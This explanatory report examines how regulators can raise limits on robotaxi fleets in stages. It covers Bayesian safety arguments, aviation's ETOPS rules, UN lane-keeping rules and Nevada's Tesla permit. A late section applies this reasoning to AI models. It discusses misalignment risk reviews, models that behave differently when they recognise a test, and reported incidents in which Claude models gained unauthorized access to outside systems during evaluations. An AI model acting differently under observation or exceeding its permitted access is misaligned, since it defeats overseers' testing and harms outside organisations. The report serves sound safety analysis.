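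Their method is a form of Bayesian inference, which starts with a belief about how safe the system is, called a prior, and updates it as evidence arrives. Normally an analyst has to assign a probability to every possible accident rate, and few people could defend such detailed figures. With conservative Bayesian inference, the analyst needs only a belief they can justify, and assumes the worst about everything else.

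Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a system will never cause a particular kind of accident. The other 10% is the chance that it has a fault that will eventually cause one, at an unknown rate. The system has had no such accident so far.

1. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through all the operation so far without an accident.
2. A clean record makes a fault less likely. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a fault falls from 0.1 to 0.1x ÷ (0.9 + 0.1x).
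3. If the next stage is r times as long as all past operation, a faulty system gets through it with probability x^r.
4. The overall chance that the next stage is free of accidents is therefore (0.9 + 0.1x^(1+r)) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1x).
5. Nobody knows x, so the analyst uses the value that makes this chance as low as possible.

After a stage without accidents, the worst case is a moderately severe fault, because a more severe one would probably have caused an accident already and a very mild one probably won't cause one in the next stage either.

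Suppose the next stage involves as much exposure as all past operation, and let x be the probability that a faulty system gets through that much exposure without an accident. The risk of an accident in the next stage is highest when x is 0.487. In that case, accident-free operation so far has lowered the probability of a fault from 10% to 5.1%, and a faulty system has a 51% chance of an accident in the next stage. Multiplying the two gives a 2.6% risk, so the chance of an accident-free stage is at least 97.4%.

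If the next stage is nine times as long as all past exposure, the worst value of x is 0.768. The probability of a fault is still 7.9%, and a faulty system is now 91% likely to have an accident, so the chance of an accident-free stage falls to 92.9%. For a stage five times as long, the same formula gives a 94% chance, which matches the figure Bishop and colleagues report.

### How large the next step can be

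For a given prior, the worst-case risk under this method depends only on the size of the next stage relative to the miles already driven. A company with 10,000 clean miles that wants to drive another 10,000 gets the same 97.4% as a company with 10 million that wants to drive another 10 million. A city could therefore set its limits as multiples of the miles a fleet has already driven.

With smaller steps, an analyst also needs less initial confidence that the system is free of faults. Bishop and colleagues calculated how much initial confidence the analyst needs to reach a given level of confidence in the next stage.

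| Next stage as a multiple of past exposure | Prior needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An analyst who initially gives a system only a 50% chance of being fault-free can still be 95% confident that it will operate safely through a stage one-fifth as long as its safe operating history. If the stage is a hundred times as long as that history, the history adds almost nothing to the analyst's initial 50% confidence.

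Because SFCTA's proposal does not cap mileage, its stages can vary greatly in length. In the simulation, Omicron's first commercial stage added 57% to its driverless mileage. The second was 8.5 times as long as everything before it, and the third about ten times. However, the regulator kept reviewing the results during those stages.

Splitting a long stage into shorter ones helps because someone can stop the expansion after an accident, while the fleet is still small. The miles themselves are no safer, so if nobody would change anything at the extra gates, the worst-case chance of getting through the whole distance stays at 92.9%.

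A growing fleet also uses up its allowance faster. Bishop and colleagues consider a case in which past operation supports five times as much further operation. A fleet of constant size that has run for a year can then run for five more. If the company adds vehicles at a steady rate, the same allowance lasts only about a year and a half.

In another of the paper's examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years without an accident. That is enough evidence for another ten years of operation with the same number of vehicles. If the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, that period shrinks to ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period never drops below about 15 months. A regulator could use this calculation to decide how quickly a fleet may grow, as well as how large it may be.

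The weakest point is the prior, which has to come from the quality of the design and the testing. Engineers have misjudged those badly before. Bishop and colleagues cite the first version of the Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

They think it plausible that simple machines in controlled places, such as a self-moving crane in a factory, have a high chance of zero faults, but not that cars on public roads do. For cars they suggest a weaker belief, that the accident rate is below a very small figure. In their example, a company is 80% confident that its cars have no more than one accident per 100 million kilometers, and wants 90% confidence in each step. It can test one car for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. That gives it 13 vehicle-months of experience, enough to run the nine cars for about four more months. The approximation holds only for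 early testing, up to about 100 vehicle-months.

The method also assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change, and it has no way to rebuild confidence after an accident. If the analyst's confidence rests on the claim that an accident will never happen, one accident destroys that confidence. That is reasonable in the first few thousand miles, but any large fleet will eventually have an accident, even if it is acceptably safe. Bishop and colleagues say their method is inadequate for that later period.

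### Leading indicators

Because serious accidents are rare, regulators and companies also watch more common events that may warn of danger, such as near misses, disengagements and unplanned stops. Safety researchers call these events leading indicators and the accidents themselves lagging indicators.

Unplanned stops provide usable numbers much sooner than injuries do. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. Omicron would have had 96 unplanned stops of over two minutes after about 470,000 miles. At the placeholder injury rate, it would have needed 128 million miles to have 96 injuries. When it failed the collision standard, it had made 63 unplanned stops of that length, enough to estimate the stop rate to within about 25%. Its one collision was consistent with any rate from 8 to 1,800 collisions per 100 million miles.

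A precise stop rate is useful as evidence of safety only if stops are related to injuries. Bishop and colleagues call that relationship the major concern with leading indicators. SFCTA's simulation can't be used to test the relationship, because the software generated stops and collisions from separate rates. Between the end of the second commercial stage and the end of the simulation, Omicron's stop rate fell from about 12,300 to 10,000 per 100 million miles while its injury rate rose from 51 to 64. Stops still matter in themselves because a stalled car can block an ambulance.

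Minor crashes are closer to the outcome that regulators care about, but they can mislead too. In Waymo's human benchmarks, about one injury crash in 18 involves a serious injury or death. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. This may be partly because Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. The human ratio overestimated the danger here but could underestimate it for another system, so a regulator should check the ratio for each system as serious crashes accumulate.

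### Checking again and again

The pass rates in the earlier table assume that a regulator checks once. Regulators usually check every month or quarter, and each extra check is another chance for a safe fleet to fail or a dangerous one to pass.

A fleet with half the collision rate that SFCTA's standard permits can still fail by chance. If the regulator checks once, at 1 million miles, the fleet fails only if it has had two or more collisions, which has a 14% chance of happening. If the regulator monitors the running rate throughout, the fleet also fails if it has a single collision in the first 758,000 miles, and the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 40%.

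An unsafe fleet is more likely to pass if the company can keep trying until its record looks good. A fleet with twice the permitted injury rate has a 20% chance of passing at the 2-million-mile gate. If the company may advance after a failure as soon as its running rate falls below the standard, the chance of passing by 5 million miles rises to 30%. If the regulator instead checks only once, at 5 million miles, the chance is 6%.

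Clinical trials have the same problem, so statisticians set the schedule of checks in advance and require stronger evidence at the early ones. A regulator can do this for decisions to move to the next stage and still act at once on a serious crash. Wrongly pausing expansion for three months does much less harm than wrongly allowing the fleet to grow fivefold.

### Coarse failure records

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) showed that missing detail about past failures can harm a safety assessment even when the calculation assumes the worst.

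Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor, a part of a self-driving system that either allows a planned maneuver or intervenes. It can fail by intervening when the maneuver is safe or by allowing a dangerous one. A detailed record lists the two kinds of failure separately, while a coarse record gives only the total. Salako and Muhammad used conservative Bayesian inference to ask how much operation would justify 95% confidence that the overall failure rate is low enough.

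If the monitor has never failed, the detailed and coarse records give the same answer because there are no failures to classify. After a single failure, the answers differ. In one case, the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. To restore the lost confidence, it must make about 10 trillion more if the analyst uses the detailed record, roughly a thousand times as many as with the coarse record. If the analyst cannot rule out that a good monitor would almost never make one of the two errors, no number of further correct decisions is enough.

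The type of failure can be evidence. Suppose a good monitor might intervene unnecessarily now and then but would almost never allow a dangerous maneuver. If a monitor's one recorded failure was allowing a dangerous maneuver, it is probably not a good monitor. An analyst who knows only that there was one failure has to treat it as an average failure and misses this warning. The analyst's calculation is then too optimistic given what happened, even though it is conservative for the data it uses.

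Salako and Muhammad suggest that analysts who cannot recover the detail repeat the calculation for every possible breakdown of the failures and use the lowest resulting confidence. With two failures, there are three breakdowns to check: both of one kind, both of the other, or one of each.

They also tested the assumption that failures are independent, which the Poisson model relies on. If the analyst has any doubt about this assumption, worst-case confidence rises at first as successes accumulate but eventually falls toward zero, because a very long run without failures may only mean that the system has stayed in easy conditions.

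These results concern the decisions of one software component and do not give a rate of injuries per mile. They also depend on someone correctly judging whether each intervention was necessary, which may require simulating what would have happened without it.

Outsiders often lack even a rough record of how driverless taxis perform. Since January 2025, California's Public Utilities Commission has required operators to report more detail about collisions, complaints and stopped vehicles, but the San Francisco County Transportation Authority found that the first reports were heavily redacted at the companies' request.

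## Does safety at one stage carry over to the next?

The rule of three and the Poisson model assume that a fleet's injury rate stays constant while the fleet builds up its record. Using that record to predict the next stage, as in confidence bootstrapping, also assumes that the rate will stay the same after the gate. According to Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a stable rate requires a finished version of the vehicle, operating in conditions that do not change.

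An expansion deliberately changes the operating conditions, and often the vehicle too. SFCTA's gate into the second commercial stage relaxes four limits at once, and the gate into the third relaxes six.

The miles relevant to any one situation can be a small part of the total. Salako and Muhammad assess a safety monitor only within a fixed set of operating conditions, for example signalized urban intersections in dry daylight, at 22 to 34 miles per hour, with one software version. They exclude decisions made under conditions that differ only in speed.

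Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles without an injury, 2% of them in rain. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its overall injury rate is 60 per 100 million miles. For the 100,000 rainy miles alone, the bound is 3,000 per 100 million, which is 40 times SFCTA's placeholder rate for human drivers. If the next stage opens the service in a much wetter city, the overall bound is badly misleading.

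### New places and weather

Risk can rise even if every situation in the new place is familiar, because the cars may meet the difficult ones more often. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the example of a car that drives in the same city all year. Adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of what it meets in autumn and winter and 9% in spring and summer. If the car is ten times as likely to fail in an adverse scenario as in an ordinary one, its overall failure rate is 25% higher in the colder months, and if it is a hundred times as likely, 50% higher. A regulator could allow for a difference of that size with a safety margin.

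Choosing a margin is much harder for situations the fleet has never encountered. A company that has never driven in snow has no snowy miles to put into the formula, so its record gives no upper bound. It must rely on simulation, closed tracks and safety drivers, as it did before its first stage. California's draft rules take this approach to new areas.

The human benchmark also changes from place to place. Some types of road are several times deadlier than others for human drivers, so a fleet that moves onto more dangerous roads may injure more people per mile while still driving better than the humans there. A regulator with one fixed threshold might cut that fleet back, while one that used the local injury rate for human drivers would not.

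### Higher speed

Raising a car's top speed from 25 to 35 miles per hour nearly doubles its braking distance and its kinetic energy in a crash at that speed, because both grow with the square of speed.

| Speed (mph) | Kinetic energy compared with 25 mph | Speed left at the point where a car braking from 25 mph would have stopped (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 30 | 1.44 | 17 |
| 35 | 1.96 | 24 |
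| 40 | 2.56 | 31 |
| 65 | 6.76 | 60 |

The last column assumes that both cars start braking at the same point and brake equally hard. In practice the faster car travels further before its brakes engage, so the true figures are worse.

An encounter that ends in a near miss when the car is traveling at 25 miles per hour can end in a collision with an impact speed of 24 miles per hour when the car is traveling at 35. A record from the slower stage may still show how often pedestrians step out in front of the cars, but its injury count doesn't apply to the faster stage. An analyst could replay the near misses in simulation at the higher speed, provided the simulation accurately models how other people would react.

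California's rules would let a company raise its cars' speed from 25 to 40 miles per hour without asking permission, and at 40 the cars would have about two and a half times as much kinetic energy.

### Software updates

An update replaces part of the system that produced the safety record. If the company with 17 taxis releases a new version every month, no version drives more than about 71,000 miles. After a month without injuries, the upper bound on the injury rate is about 4,200 per 100 million miles, compared with 353 after a year without injuries on one version.

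Zhao and colleagues give one argument for still counting miles driven before a software update. Many automated vehicles have a separate safety subsystem, which may only bring the vehicle to a safe stop and can be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. If this subsystem catches nearly all of the main software's errors and doesn't itself change, the vehicle's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant through small updates. The argument is weaker for a large update, because the new software makes different errors and the subsystem may not catch them equally well. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat a thorough retraining as a change in the failure rate.

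Companies can also introduce the update itself in stages, as *Staged rollouts become safety evidence* (Sanghi, 2026) describes. The company first installs the new version on a small group of vehicles and compares a set of measurements with thresholds agreed in advance, for a fixed period. If the measurements stay within the thresholds, it moves on to a larger group. Otherwise it pauses the rollout, corrects the update or restores the old version.

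Sanghi, an engineer at the industrial vehicle company Cyngn, gives the example of an update that passes its functional tests but leaves the onboard computer with too little spare capacity, so the perception software starts to drop out or restart on some hardware. These failures are easier to trace in a small first group than across a whole fleet, where they look random. Sanghi's article draws on experience and offers no fleet data. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have a system for managing software updates but does not require staged releases.

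The method assumes that the first group resembles the rest of the fleet and that harmful faults appear quickly. Restarts appear quickly, but injuries usually take longer. Suppose a company with 1,000 taxis tries an update on 50 of them for two weeks, during which they drive about 96,000 miles in total. Even if the update raised their injury rate to ten times SFCTA's placeholder rate for human drivers, there would be about an even chance that they injured nobody.

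### Faults, habits and attacks that grow with the fleet

A larger fleet accumulates miles faster, but it does not encounter every hazard more often. In a city with one major power cut a year, a fleet of 17 taxis and a fleet of 1,000 would each go through one, although the larger fleet drives 59 times as far. If the cars cannot cope with dead traffic signals, up to 17 would be stranded in the small fleet and up to 1,000 in the large one. Firefighters can get around a few stalled cars much more easily than hundreds, so the harm per car may also rise. If no power cut occurred during the small fleet's stage, its record contains no evidence of how the cars handle one, however many miles they drove.

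People may also adapt to driverless taxis. Pedestrians who learn that a taxi always stops for them may begin to step out in front of it, and human drivers may cut in more aggressively. These habits would probably develop only once the taxis were common, so they might not appear during a small first stage.

Deliberate attacks fit the Poisson model even less well, because it treats dangerous situations as chance events, while an attacker searches for one that works and then repeats it. A fault that ordinary traffic would expose once in 100 million miles could cause harm every day once someone knows how to trigger it. A large fleet is also a more attractive target than a pilot program.

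### Carrying evidence across a change

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose using conservative Bayesian inference to give partial weight to evidence collected before a change. Engineers often either count every earlier mile or discard the whole record. In the proposed method, the analyst states how confident they are that the failure rate is very low in each setting, and how confident they are that the new setting is no worse than the old one.

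In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving.

1. The analyst is 80% confident beforehand that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, in each season.
2. Because summer has fewer adverse scenarios, the analyst is 90% confident that it is no worse than winter.
3. The analyst wants to know how confident they can be that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

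In the paper, 200 failure-free summer scenarios with no winter record give a confidence of 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 90%. About 120 extra summer scenarios would have the same effect, so one summer scenario is worth roughly eight winter ones. The benefit of adding winter scenarios levels off because they cannot resolve the analyst's 10% doubt that summer is no worse than winter.

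The example is of limited use to a regulator because it moves from harder conditions to easier ones. Zhao and colleagues also consider a vehicle that moves to a "less stressful" environment. Most gates lead to harder conditions, such as denser streets, higher speeds and worse weather, where the analyst can't honestly claim that the new setting is no worse. The software also stays the same in the seasonal example. Salako and Muhammad cite related work on vehicles that have changed, but it too assumes that the change was an improvement.

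Another approach is to divide the evidence by component. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes how engineers can update a safety case during operation by tracking how reliably each safety barrier works and recalculating the overall risk. If an expansion affects only one barrier, the evidence for the others may remain useful. But the initial figures come from tests before deployment, so engineers must first show that those tests represent real operation.

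### Why a weaker AI model's record says little about a stronger one

A delivery robot that cannot exceed three miles per hour will rarely injure anyone seriously, even if it is bad at detecting pedestrians. Similarly, a weak AI model may have a clean record because it lacks the ability to do serious harm, and that record does not show what it would do with more ability.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that as of July 2026 there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed as a best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It agreed mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good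 enough. If limited capabilities keep the risk low, a stronger model needs a new argument that it is safe. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Its review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report.

Anthropic limits some of its claims to models no more capable than the one it assessed. Its February 2026 assessment of the risks from automating AI research covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that the assessment therefore did not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. As with the car that moves from winter to summer, the evidence carries over to the easier case, here less capable models, but the developer wants to move to more capable ones.

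Older models still provide some evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that experience with earlier models makes severe, widespread misalignment unlikely in the newer ones, which the company trained in similar ways. This inference is reasonable if similar training produces similar dispositions. But the report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale."

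Inferring that the next stage will be safe would be less risky if capability increased in small steps, but recent increases have been large. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. On METR's largely software tasks, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a developer that switched to the latest model after a six-month stage would get one that could handle tasks about three times as long, or about ten times as long after a year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also found that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

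Kinniment and colleagues report that capabilities are getting harder to measure as well. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR needed harder tasks to find one, and in the meantime relied partly on trends and on information from Anthropic. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have also saturated, so they can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

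Open-ended work is harder to score. METR's November tests included some, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful. That suggests a weakness in the models' judgement, but a regulator couldn't use it to measure whether the next model is only slightly more capable.

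### Models that recognize a test

Developers run many of their safety tests before release. The results carry over to real use only if the model behaves the same way there as it did in testing, and a model that can tell when it is being tested might behave differently.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of certain high-stakes situations, but never when it recognizes a test. If 1,000 tests were run and it recognized none of them, they would reveal about ten cases of misbehavior. If it recognizes 90% of them, they would reveal one case on average, with a 37% chance of revealing none. If it recognizes 99%, the chance of revealing none rises to about 90%. Running more tests of the same kind helps only slowly, because only those the model mistakes for real use can reveal the misbehavior.

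In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested may have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. Anthropic considers its current assessment robust to this problem but acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

A model can also mistake real operation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The incidents show that a supposed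 test can cause real harm, so developers can't assume that testing poses no risk to outsiders. They don't show how the models would have acted if they had known that the systems were real.

### Changing one condition at a time

If a regulator makes small changes, more of the old evidence stays useful. When only the top speed rises, from 25 to 30 miles per hour, the record still shows how the cars handle the same streets, hours and weather. If injuries then increase, the regulator also has a likely cause. A company can isolate the effect of a software change by running the old and new versions on the same streets at the same time, so that a wet month or a street festival affects both.

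Small changes also limit exposure to unknown risk. Suppose the fleet with 5 million injury-free miles, whose upper bound is 60 injuries per 100 million miles, enters new conditions where the injury rate is ten times that bound. If the next million miles are all in the new conditions, the expected number of injuries is six. If only a tenth of those miles are, the expected number is at most about 1.1, and about half of that comes from the familiar conditions.

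If a company had to drive 5 million miles after each of the six changes at SFCTA's final gate, it would need to drive 30 million miles in all. A fleet of 50 taxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 12 years to cover that distance.

Changing one condition at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. A car may cope with rain at 25 miles per hour and with dry roads at 35, yet fail to stop in time on a wet road at 35. Some conditions have to change together, since a company can't sensibly test a car on freeways at 25 miles per hour. Others change without anyone approving them in advance. Winter may start in the middle of a stage, and a company that discovers a security flaw has to update its software even if that interrupts a clean record.

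A new round of training can change many of an AI model's abilities at once. When a developer replaces one model with another, it can keep the users, permissions and monitoring the same, but it cannot reliably limit the change to a single ability. It can instead say in advance which future models an assessment will cover. Anthropic did this, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when it argued that its findings on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to later models within a specified scope. The developer must then recognize when a new model falls outside that scope, which becomes harder as models' abilities exceed what the tests can measure.

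## How have regulators raised limits in practice?

Over four decades, aviation regulators have gradually raised the limit on how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport where it could land. They tied each increase to a published measure of reliability. The UN's forum on vehicle standards and Nevada took a different approach. In 2022, the forum more than doubled the speed limit for automated lane keeping, and in the summer of 2026, Nevada raised Tesla's robotaxi limit in Las Vegas from ten cars to 5,000.

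### Twin-engine airliners

If one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails over an ocean, the crew has to reach an airport on the other engine. The longer that takes, the greater the chance that the second engine fails too. In 1953, US regulators restricted these aircraft to routes within 60 minutes of an adequate airport at single-engine speed. Jet engines later proved far more reliable than the piston engines of the time, but the rule still forced twin-engine jets to take longer routes across the Atlantic than aircraft with three or four engines.

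The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits how far, in minutes of flying time, a twin-engine airliner may be from a diversion airport. It raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and to 180 in 1988, through Advisory Circulars 120-42 and 120-42A. In 2007 it wrote the scheme, known as ETOPS, into regulation and allowed approvals beyond 180 minutes. It approved the Boeing 777 for 330 minutes in 2011. Pilots fly these aircraft, so the limit does not restrict automation, but regulators set and raised it much as they might a limit on driverless cars.

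The main evidence is the in-flight shutdown rate, which is how often an engine stops or the crew turns it off during flight. Regulators average it over 12 months across all aircraft worldwide with the same combination of airframe and engine. Appendix K to Part 25 of the US aviation regulations sets a stricter rate for each longer limit.

| Permitted diversion time | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines on an eight-hour flight |
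|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 12.5 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 52 million |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 114 million |

The last column is a simple calculation, not part of the regulation. If r is the shutdown rate per engine-hour, T the length of the flight in hours and d the diversion time in hours, the chance that either engine shuts down during the flight is about 2rT, and the chance that the other then fails before landing is about rd. The chance of losing both is therefore about 2r²Td. Because the rate is squared, cutting it from 0.05 to 0.02 reduces the risk more than the extra hour of diversion increases it. At the maximum permitted rates, a flight under the 180-minute limit is about a quarter as likely to lose both engines as one under the 120-minute limit.

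The formula assumes that the two engines fail independently, but contaminated fuel can stop both, and so can a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. US rules therefore restrict airlines from doing the same critical work on both engines during one maintenance visit.

Under the standard route to approval, the world fleet must first accumulate 250,000 engine-hours. A fleet exactly at the 180-minute standard of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours would have about five shutdowns in that time. A fleet with a true rate of 0.05 would have only about a 1.5% chance of recording five or fewer. This requirement separates good fleets from bad ones much better than an injury count after a million miles of driving, because engine shutdowns are common enough to measure.

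Engine failures on twin-engine aircraft are clearly relevant to the accident that regulators fear, since losing both engines starts with losing one. The link between a robotaxi's unplanned stops and its injury rate is much less certain. An engine's chance of failing depends little on how far away the nearest airport is, so airlines could gather most of the evidence on routes that the old limit already allowed, whereas a robotaxi company cannot learn how its cars handle freeways by driving them on residential streets.

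After the aircraft is approved, each airline still needs its own approval. Under the 1988 guidance, an airline needed about a year's experience with the aircraft before it could fly 120-minute routes, and about another year on those routes before it could fly 180-minute ones. Under the current US rules, an airline that wants to go beyond 240 minutes must have spent at least two years flying under limits of 180 minutes or more, including at least one year at 240.

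Other conditions remain after approval. The airline must choose diversion airports with acceptable weather and carry enough fuel to reach them on one engine. The system that suppresses cargo fires must last for the whole diversion plus 15 minutes. If an airline's own shutdown rate rises above a set level, it must look for common causes and report to the FAA within 30 days, but it does not automatically return to a shorter limit.

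Regulators have also let manufacturers skip the early stages. The Boeing 777 already had approval for 180 minutes when it entered service in 1995. In place of a service record, Boeing had to show that the design dealt with the causes of shutdowns on earlier aircraft, and the engines went through long endurance tests. Current rules require 3,000 simulated flights for an engine approved this way. This worked because manufacturers had decades of data on how similar engines fail. A company developing a new kind of driving software has far fewer known past failures to design against.

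### Automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate a car within its lane while the driver looks away from the road. When it took effect in January 2021, it allowed these systems to operate only at speeds up to 60 km/h, and only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions. In practice, drivers could use them only in motorway traffic jams.

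In June 2022 the UN's vehicle forum voted to raise the cap from 60 to 130 km/h and to allow automated lane changes. The amendment took effect the following January. A car has 4.7 times as much kinetic energy at 130 km/h as at 60. With fairly firm braking of 5 meters per second squared, it needs about 130 meters to stop once the brakes engage, compared with 28 meters at the lower speed.

Very few cars had used the system by then. Honda had leased 100 cars with a similar traffic-jam feature in Japan. Mercedes-Benz, which received the first approval under the regulation in December 2021, had begun selling its version in Germany about five weeks before the vote. If each Honda had driven itself for 1,000 miles without injuring anyone, that record would still have been consistent, by the rule of three, with an injury rate 40 times the US average for human drivers. A long record at 60 km/h would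 also have been little evidence about crashes at twice that speed.

The regulation relies on engineering requirements for the higher speeds. A manufacturer can get approval for a given speed only if the car's sensors can detect obstacles far enough ahead for the car to stop. The car must also avoid collisions that an attentive human driver could avoid, for instance when another vehicle cuts in. An approval authority runs tests on a track and on the road and audits how the manufacturer manages safety. None of these requirements sets a minimum mileage at 60 km/h or a crash rate that a manufacturer must achieve before its cars can go faster.

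Governments voted to raise the general cap by 70 km/h in one step, but national authorities still had to approve each model. In December 2024, two and a half years after the vote, Germany's authority approved an increase of 35 km/h for the Mercedes system, to 95 km/h. This separate review of each model made the UN's large step less risky than it looks.

The restrictions on road type stayed in place. A driver must still sit behind the wheel and take over when the car signals, and the car must stop on its own if the driver does not respond. The car records when the automation is in control, and the manufacturer must monitor how the system performs in service.

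The broader UN rules on automated driving that the forum approved in June 2026 rely even less on a single number. The manufacturer must specify and justify the conditions in which its vehicle can drive itself, including the speed. This suits vehicles that differ widely in ability, but outsiders have no common cap or crash rate to check a decision against.

### Ten robotaxis on the Strip

Tesla's robotaxi subsidiary applied in June 2026 to operate in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. The request covers up to 5,000 vehicles in the first 12 months, with service to two airports, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026).

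Nine days after applying to the Nevada Transportation Authority for a full permit, Tesla asked to start on a small scale while the agency considered the application. Louis Csoka, one of the agency's three commissioners, agreed on June 25, and the interim permit followed on July 27. The agency's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026) includes both documents, along with the papers for the decision on the full permit.

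The interim permit allowed Tesla to operate ten cars, only in the corridor around the Las Vegas Strip and on roads with speed limits of 45 miles per hour or less. It could not pick up passengers within a quarter of a mile of Harry Reid International Airport without further approval. Tesla had to tell passengers before each trip that the car had no driver, provide "appropriate human supervision", and report any accident, security incident or disabled car within five working days.

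On August 20, the commissioners voted unanimously to allow Tesla up to 5,000 cars in the first 12 months of its full permit (Nevada Transportation Authority, 2026), which made the cap 500 times what it had been 24 days earlier.

Ten cars could not have produced much evidence in that time. At 50,000 miles a year each, they would have covered about 33,000 miles in total. Even with ten times the average injury rate of human drivers, they would have had a 78% chance of injuring nobody. It isn't clear that they carried any passengers. Gioino (2026), in *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits*, reported the day before the vote that no start date for rides had been announced.

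The ten-car period was never meant as a test for the larger fleet. Csoka's order stated that the interim approval "neither limits nor provides any guarantee of a final approval". It set no standard for the ten cars to meet and gave no reason for choosing ten. A company operated, or could have operated, under a small cap and then received a much larger one, but the larger cap was not conditional on performance under the smaller one.

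### Why Tesla's safety record did not affect the decision

Under Nevada law, the Authority must issue a robotaxi permit within 30 days of receiving a complete application and finding that the company meets the requirements. Those requirements do not include a good safety record. Vaughn Hartung, the Authority's chairman, explained this in July when he ruled on an objection to a similar application from Waymo.

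A group of taxi companies had asked to take part in the Waymo case. They pointed to Waymo's recall of nearly its whole fleet after cars drove into closed highway construction zones, to cars that got stuck in crowds in San Francisco on July 4, and to a federal inquiry into robotaxis that obstructed emergency services. Hartung replied that even if all this was true, the law did not make an applicant's "historical safety performance" a criterion for a first permit, and that refusing one because of the incidents would add a test the legislature had left out.

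He gave much the same answer in August to an objection against Aviari, an Uber subsidiary that had also applied. He added that a separate agency, Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles, has authority over the driving technology. Companies certify to the department that they meet its requirements. According to EVXL's *Tesla Asks Nevada for 5,000 Robotaxis* (2026), the department approved Tesla for testing in September 2025, a week after it applied, and Tesla completed its self-certification for driverless operation by late November.

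Nevada checks safety at other points. The company must have each vehicle inspected before it enters service, and the Authority can suspend or revoke a permit later. A company therefore does not have to prove its safety before operating, which nobody could do, but the Authority can also authorize thousands of cars without first checking how often the company's existing cars crash.

Robert McGaha, a Nevada resident, asked the Authority to require that information from Tesla. He wanted the total miles its cars had driven autonomously, crashes per million miles, every crash report sent to the federal government, records of human interventions and an independent safety assessment. He cited a press analysis that put the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at about four times that of human drivers. That rate is uncertain because it is based on 14 crashes, and official reports on automated cars can include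 minor bumps that human drivers would never report. But the Authority could have asked Tesla for better figures.

Outsiders could not find the missing information because Tesla had asked the Authority to keep parts of its application confidential, including its plan for introducing the service. Csoka read the unredacted application in private and ruled that the redactions were proper. A limousine trade association appealed, arguing that Tesla had to justify each redaction separately and could not keep the material secret forever.

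The nonprofit Mothers Against Drunk Driving wrote in support of robotaxis but took no position on which company's technology the state should approve. Crashes killed 417 people in Nevada in 2024, and a third of those deaths involved a driver impaired by alcohol. The group's argument is a good reason to want safe robotaxis soon, but it doesn't help the Authority decide whether a particular company should be allowed ten vehicles or 5,000.

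### Where the number 5,000 came from

According to the agenda for the August meeting, staff had finished investigating Tesla's application, but the papers include no staff report and no calculation of a safe fleet size. Each company received the number it had requested: 5,000 for Tesla, 1,000 for Waymo and 1,000 for Aviari.

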